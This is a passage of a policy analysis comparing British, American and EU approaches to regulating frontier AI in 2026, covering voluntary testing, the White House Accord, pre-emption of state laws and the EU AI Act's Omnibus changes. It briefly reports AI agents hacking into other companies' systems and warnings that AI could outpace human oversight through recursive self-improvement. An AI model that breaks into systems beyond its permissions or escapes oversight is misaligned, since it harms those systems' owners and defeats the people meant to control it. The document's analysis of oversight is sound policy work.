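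In February 2026 the lab had no list of rules it could relax. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had just consulted on the lab's design and had not settled it. He named human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property as the red lines most on his mind. When the committee's chair asked whether the lab would test AI systems for risks to human rights, Narayan promised to write once the design was complete.

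Under British constitutional law, a minister cannot suspend an Act of Parliament without Parliament's authority, so a lab could switch off statutory rules only if legislation allowed it. Without such legislation, it could relax only what regulators already control, such as their own guidance and their choice of which breaches to pursue.

The other initiative, the Regulatory Innovation Office, is meant to speed new technologies through the regulatory system. Narayan described a fund it had announced to build regulators' expertise in AI, but he mentioned no power to suspend or rewrite rules. The fund could even make enforcement stricter by helping officials keep up with offenders, who he worried were automating faster than the officials policing them.

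Neither initiative does much for frontier developers, because Britain has no rules on frontier AI to relax. The lab would mainly help firms that want to use AI in heavily regulated fields, so a government could in principle combine it with strict rules for developers.

Parliament had already loosened one important rule nationwide through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which narrowed the limits on decisions made by machines alone. Chakrabarti said the limits now apply only to decisions that use the most sensitive personal data. Narayan denied that anyone had lost a right, since people must still be told about automated decisions and can still contest them or ask for a human to step in. Both descriptions are accurate. The Act is a fairly mild regulatory rollback because it permits automated decisions in more situations but keeps the main safeguards.

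### The autumn of 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet meetings. In August, Narayan made tighter rules conditional on voluntary testing failing to protect the public. That condition is difficult to apply because officials might never learn that the voluntary system had failed if a developer withheld a model or concealed an incident.

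Pressure for a law grew in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, with duties proportionate to each system's risks, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. More than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

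At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers whom Breese consulted disagreed. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position. Training a model on copyrighted material without permission can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A developer that buys licences may train whatever it likes. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its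 claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a safety law. It protects the owners of training data and applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. A company can also train its model abroad, as most frontier developers do, and then sell access to British customers.

Business Quarter reports that the government answered the Joint Committee on 20 November by stressing the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. By then the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, so two parliamentary committees had asked for legislation in a span of about ten weeks.

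### The AISI letter

Burnham's own position changed ten days after that reply. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. The DWP had suffered a cyber attack the week before, and he believed that AI tools had made it possible. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of that increase could reflect organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

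He had also received a letter, dated the previous day, from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the passages he read out, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development and might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the present course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

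De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might be available only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relies on Politico's reporting.

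Some news reports made the letter sound more definite than its quoted passages. The Straits Times reports AISI as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's comment on the letter, and the directors call the extent of the process highly uncertain.

The letter is good evidence for one part of Narayan's theory, because an institute without legal powers had learned enough to alarm the Prime Minister, and the government published its warning within a day. But the letter also counts against the theory as a whole. If nobody can show that safety techniques will work on the next models, testing those models can reveal problems but cannot establish that they are safe. A law could not supply techniques that are known to work, but it could let someone stop a developer from going ahead without them.

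### A Manchester Compact before a British bill

Burnham's main response was diplomatic. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in that city. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four principles as a starting point:

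1. Control. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Transparency. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification. Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI for good. Developers build AI for public benefit and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

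Two of these principles closely match requirements of assurance, since transparency provides information and verification provides an independent check. There is no stated standard yet, but AISI plans to publish proposals for one before the G20 meets in Miami. The principles do not include a power to act on a bad result. Burnham spoke of being able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong, but he did not say which authority could overrule a developer that refused. Taken literally, the fourth principle would rule out open-weight versions of dangerous models.

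Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could matter because AI affects nearly every department, and Narayan had told MPs in February that each department was responsible for its own ethics and compliance. A committee under the Prime Minister can settle disputes between departments, but it cannot give AISI or any regulator new legal powers.

10 Downing Street reports that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, though for now they can decline.

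When the MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are based abroad, so an agreement among large economies would cover far more of what they do than a British law could. It would also reduce the fear that a country that regulates alone will lose investment. Burnham told Byrne that even people in the leading laboratories were becoming worried and had said intervention was needed, so companies may be more willing to accept it than they would have been a year earlier.

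But the G20, which includes the United States, decides by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. G20 agreements also have no legal force, so even a successful compact would need national laws to bind companies. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. If so, it is hard to justify postponing domestic law until other countries agree, because until then every safeguard depends on companies' goodwill. Britain could pass a narrow law on testing and incident reporting now and amend it to match a compact once there is one.

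The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough, who wrote on the website UnHerd that Burnham deserved some credit for changing his view, but that taking so long reflected poorly on him.

### What the cyber bill allows

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a new AI law before Parliament. 10 Downing Street says it would toughen the cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill would also require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raise the fines for breaking the rules.

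These duties protect the potential victims of an attack. A water company would have to defend itself against AI-assisted hackers and report a serious breach, but the company whose model the hackers used would not have to show that its safeguards were adequate. A minister explained in May 2026, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, that the bill covers data centres because of the cyber risks they face. Covering data centres does not bring the models running inside them under the bill.

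The attack that Burnham emphasised also shows a limit of the bill. It hit a government department, and the government has promised only an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Business Quarter notes that the bill does provide ways to add further regulatory requirements, so ministers might use it to move faster than a separate AI bill would allow. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

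### Which requirements does British law supply?

For everyday harms, British law supplies much of what assurance requires, though mostly after a system is released. Equality and data protection law set standards. The privacy regulator can investigate, check a company's claims for itself, impose fines and order changes. But a breach may go unnoticed, and nobody has mapped the gaps across the whole economy.

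For frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, the law provides none of the four, and the Commons committee lists all four as gaps. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October could provide access and a compulsory check if Parliament passes it. For now, AISI's tests are voluntary for developers, and no official has a specific power to hold back a model that does badly in them.

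## How has the United States combined the two?

The US federal government had a binding rule for frontier developers but dropped it in January 2025. Since then it has relied on voluntary tests and commitments, although an alarming new model in spring 2026 led officials to consider much stricter measures. Meanwhile, several states have passed their own laws, which the White House has repeatedly tried to override.

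### Fifteen months of compulsory reporting

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order (a President's instruction to federal agencies) on the safe development of AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a President make demands of industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Officials therefore got some of the information that assurance requires, but they couldn't hold back a model based on it.

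The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports would have made this routine. It was still not final when President Trump returned to office and, as Mondaq notes, revoked Biden's order on his first day. The order covered many other subjects, so the reporting duty may not have been Trump's main target. Still, revoking it was a clear regulatory rollback that saved perhaps 15 companies a modest amount of paperwork. It also showed that a safety duty based on an executive order has little protection, since the next President can cancel it with a signature.

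### Testing by agreement

Under Biden, the Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". He complained that national security had long been a cover for censorship and regulation. But the institute's job changed much less than he implied. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, it would still evaluate models, work with industry on voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with companies. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, and it too kept testing models.

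The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), followed in July. In it, the administration told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, but also wanted CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks. The two instructions are compatible as long as companies agree to the tests, because such a plan cannot compel them.

Many companies did agree. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the plan. EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reproduces the announcement, says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Although CAISI has no legal right to access, developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what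 a model would do for someone who got past them. Specialists from other agencies take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

CAISI did this work on very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended that September, and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, CAISI's yearly budget is at most a twentieth of the cost of one. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 deal also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to evaluate Chinese capabilities and foreign models.

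Trump's top science and technology official and members of both parties agree that CAISI, the main federal tester of frontier models, is short of money. In July 2026 the official, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. The committee had already unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

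### What changed after Mythos?

In spring 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own and at scale. By early May, National Law Review reports, the administration was considering requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The administration had spent over a year cutting AI rules, and a licensing requirement would be the strongest instrument available to it.

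Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway, quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back version with no new mandatory rules.

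The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). A developer that takes part may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified benchmarks to measure what the model can do. The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

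Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), overlooks CAISI's 40-odd evaluations when it describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Most or all of those evaluations happened under the same "no new rules" policy or its predecessor. The June order added a fixed review period, a bigger role for the intelligence agencies and the President's personal backing, but it kept the approach voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. This is plausible because officials who have already built the tests would find it easier to make them compulsory.

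A developer can't easily train a model to pass secret benchmarks, but the public can't tell whether the questions are hard enough, and the company still decides what to do after a bad result. Because the review window is voluntary, a developer that hands over its model may also lose up to a month to a rival that doesn't. Developers will be most tempted to skip the review when a rival is close.

In the administration's defence, it acted within weeks of the model that worried it. Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, so a President who wanted officials to see the next model before release had few faster options. That is a good reason to start with a voluntary scheme, but a much weaker reason to keep it voluntary once there has been time to write a law.

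### The White House Accord

During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he signed at the White House with leaders of six companies: OpenAI (Greg Brockman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign.

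Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
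2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. Someone independent assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is short, but it usefully covers training as well as deployment, so it could apply to break-ins like those in the summer.

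The audit can show that a company's controls work as intended, but not that the remaining risk is below a stated level, because the accord states no level. For example, if an alarm goes off every time a model tries to reach the internet, an auditor can truthfully report that the alarm works, even if the model has found another way to do damage. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will write the standard, choose the auditor and decide what to do about the results.

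Oversight under the accord likewise stays inside each company, with the board committee at the top. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Some breaches might still violate other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a firm that advertised audits it never held would risk a lawsuit. The commission would probably find it harder to pursue a firm that held the audits but ignored the findings.

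Those present disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility and treated the job as done. The text allows for Amodei's reading, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Huang said that trust and innovation are not in conflict, which is very close to what Narayan had told MPs in London. Neither remark settles whether companies can earn that trust without binding rules.

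### "Super Intelligence" and the agencies

Trump signed an executive order the same day requiring agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the order as saying the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

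The order defines "superintelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", so the term presumably covers even a spam filter, whereas researchers use it to mean smarter-than-human AI. Officials had 60 days to propose a new definition, which may matter more than the name because a definition can determine which systems a later law covers. The order imposed no safety duties.

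On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said its task was to ensure America continues to lead the world. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cyber security, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. It can therefore recommend a duty to report breaches, but it isn't a regulator and doesn't enforce the accord.

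By 12 October, CAISI had also been renamed, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That day, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Moving the officials closer to the President could give their warnings more weight, but it could also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress, since the White House promotes the industry too.

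The centre remains part of NIST. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Guidance like this could eventually supply part of the missing standard.

### Who may regulate developers?

While federal policy stayed voluntary, states began to pass binding laws, and the White House and its allies in Congress set out to stop them. An executive order can't override a state law, so this required an act of Congress. Republican leaders first put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

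A senator could vote against the ban and still support pre-emption as part of a broader law, because the ban came with no federal safety rules in exchange. But the episode did lasting damage to the cause of pre-emption. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute says that critics now label such proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone discusses what they would do.

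In December 2025, after a second attempt in Congress had failed, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws officials disliked. The Justice Department set up the team in January and later intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But National Law Review found in the spring that several other parts of the order, including the Commerce Department's list, had stalled.

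The administration returned to Congress in March 2026 with a four-page legislative framework. It recommended relying on existing agencies, setting uniform national rules and, in particular, resisting state laws that regulate how companies develop models. The framework had no legal force. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that Republican leaders hoped to attach pre-emption to a package of bills on children's online safety.

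Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer. At an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said she feared that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for America's global competitiveness. Another speaker warned that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. There is also a good safety argument for federal control, because no state is likely to match the NSA's classified tests or CAISI's access to unreleased models.

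Opponents reply that only states have acted. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the dispute to privacy, where Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive national law while states have passed their own. If Congress had blocked those state laws years ago and promised its own later, Americans might still be waiting for it.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect on assurance would depend on what replaced them. California and New York regulate frontier models, and without a federal replacement for their laws, outsiders would lose rights to information. People in other states would be affected too. A frontier developer usually sells the same model nationwide, so what it must disclose in California also informs people in Texas. The fair comparison for a federal duty is therefore the strictest state law it would displace, even though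 most states may have no comparable law.

A federal duty at least as strong as that law would not lower assurance and could raise it. Congress could also write the duty as a floor, which lets states go further. A ceiling, which stops them from doing so, gives companies more certainty, but if Congress sets it too low or the technology outgrows it, states can't make up the difference.

### The June 2026 bargain

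The most detailed attempt at a trade came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who in June 2026 published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI systems, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, companies that develop the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would take on federal duties.

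Those developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or acting dangerously without meaningful human oversight. Before each release, developers would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. Licensed independent auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems would check every six months whether it was following its plan. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years, ten times its current rate of funding.

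This would have supplied far more assurance than the accord signed three months later, because auditors would have had a legal right to see what they needed and companies that failed to comply would have been fined. The weakest part is the standard auditors would have applied. They would have measured each company against a plan the company had written, so a vague plan would have been easier to satisfy than a demanding one. A fine of $1 million a day is also small for a company with billions in revenue, unless officials find many violations at once.

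The audit and transparency duties and the freeze on the broadest state powers would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The shared deadline protects against the worst outcome, in which the duties lapse and the freeze continues, though a later Congress could still renew one without the other.

The draft would leave the costliest laws, those on everyday uses of AI, with the states. It would freeze only the laws on development, which mostly concern a few very rich companies, so the usual complaint about cost doesn't fit it very well. Its supporters have a better argument in national security, where one competent federal examiner may well be more useful than several state ones. That argument only works if the federal examiner has the necessary powers and money.

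### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic proposals mostly treat federal rules as a floor, so pre-emption by Congress is now much less likely, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

Trahan and Obernolte wrote a frontier safety bill together, the FRONTIER Act, but by the end of November Trahan was reworking it. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants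 enforceable safety standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Cantwell's proposals would cover at least three of the four requirements of assurance. Whether they would cover the fourth depends on what officials could do about a failed audit.

Passing any of this will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Democrats are also far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. Before the election, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted a stand-off in which Democrats refuse to pass broad pre-emption and Trump refuses to sign a law that leaves state rules in place. The election result has, if anything, made that more likely.

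There are some ways around it. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the same commission, thought pre-emption limited to safety testing might be politically possible. He also thought losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher bills. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A larger budget for CAISI looks like the easiest step, since Kratsios, Obernolte and senior Democrats have supported more funding and Congress must pass spending bills anyway. The extra funding would improve the testing but wouldn't give anyone the power to act on the results.

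Democrats can also get information without passing a law. Their House committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore the request for now, but from January committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that their hearings will cover the voluntary review of frontier models. A subpoena is a poor way to test a model, and it usually comes after something has gone wrong, but committees could still use one to find out whether the companies did what they promised in September.

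Trump keeps the June order, the December order and the Justice Department's team for challenging state laws, none of which needed Congress's approval. But the states are unlikely to wait for the federal government. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. National Law Review advises companies to keep complying with state laws rather than hope that Congress will override them.

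## What have the EU and other governments done?

The European Union has begun to loosen its strict AI rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Six days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

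This looks a lot like the most modest claim about coexistence, that a government can combine light rules for everyday uses with strict rules for frontier developers. Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and Canada chose lighter rules for both, and each set up a safety institute.

### What the EU postponed

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It sets two new dates for high-risk systems:

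- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

For some products the delay could last much longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and selling a single unit protects every later unit of the same design. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without complying. AI products change often, so many will lose this protection, but their makers now have a reason to keep the changes small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

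The Omnibus also narrowed some duties permanently. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery now falls largely under the separate law on machines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines now extend to firms with up to 749 employees, provided their turnover or balance sheet is also small enough. All of these changes are regulatory rollback, though most are fairly mild.

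Other parts of the same law are stricter than before. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators as well as specialised ones if such images are foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

The Omnibus also tightened supervision of frontier developers' own products. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles the AI Act, is now the main supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most well-known chatbots. It can inspect the company's premises and, if the company refuses to cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

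### Simplification or retreat?

The EU's official explanation is that companies could not reasonably comply on time. The Act left the technical detail to standards bodies, which were late, and many countries were late in setting up enforcement authorities. The Omnibus's preamble describes the resulting burden as heavier than expected and promises relief "without reducing the level of protection". National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

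Many campaigners saw the change as a retreat. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, as part of a package that would also loosen privacy rules, more than 120 civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their criticism went well beyond the AI Act, and much of it concerned the privacy proposals.

Both descriptions fit some of the facts. A duty to be accurate and robust means little to a small software firm if nobody has said how to measure either, so there was a real case for waiting. But people have less protection in the meantime. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 can still use discrimination and privacy law, but will not benefit from the checks that the AI Act was originally due to require from August 2026. The preamble's promise is defensible only as a description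 of the rules once they fully apply.

The EU did not have to delay its high-risk duties for long just because standards were late. When standards were also missing for frontier models, it let the duties begin on time and had independent experts write a code of practice as a stopgap. Copying this for high-risk uses would have been harder, since thousands of firms would have had to follow the code and many of them have no compliance staff.

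The Commission first proposed to make the delay depend on whether standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same argument for postponement in 2027.

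### Which duties remain for frontier developers?

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities are great enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the providers of such models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
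2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, explains what they involve in practice in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means that it complies with Article 55.

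Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. The code is a voluntary commitment backed by a law, while the White House Accord and Britain's testing arrangements have no such backing.

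The safety chapter is fairly demanding. According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must report to the AI Office before putting a model on the market, describing the systemic risks it found, its analysis of them and the measures it took. It must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cyber security breach within five. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also calls for evaluation throughout a model's life, so a single test before launch isn't enough.

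Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, notes that these evaluators should get deep access, including to a model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already proved safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a lot, because few organisations have the expertise and a developer in a hurry may not search thoroughly.

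The code is weakest on the stated standard. Each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge criteria that are too loose, but it has set no maximum level of risk for all models. The Omnibus made one small loosening of the frontier rules, which was to remove the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The reason given in its preamble is that such codes have limited legal effect, since following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

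The Act also leaves a gap before release, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a developer later sells the model in the EU, its risk assessment must also cover the model's development. If the developer keeps a powerful model for its own use, the Act may not cover it at all. This is a serious omission if the greatest danger comes from AI that helps to build its successors inside a laboratory.

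### Can the Commission enforce them?

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, a provider that ignored Article 55 faced no penalty from the Commission. Article 91 of the Act now lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. Article 93 lets it request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

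A developer that refuses an EU request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Although the EU can stop releases, it doesn't require a licence for them, so a developer has to report before release but need not wait for an answer.

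The regulator is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, while McNeil (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describes a new team of 38. Pour Demain, a policy group, judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate in a report cited by Lawfare. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times either figure. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent technical experts but includes no money for them.

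The office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report violations. The tool could be especially valuable because three dozen officials cannot watch every training run, and a developer's employees may notice a broken promise first.

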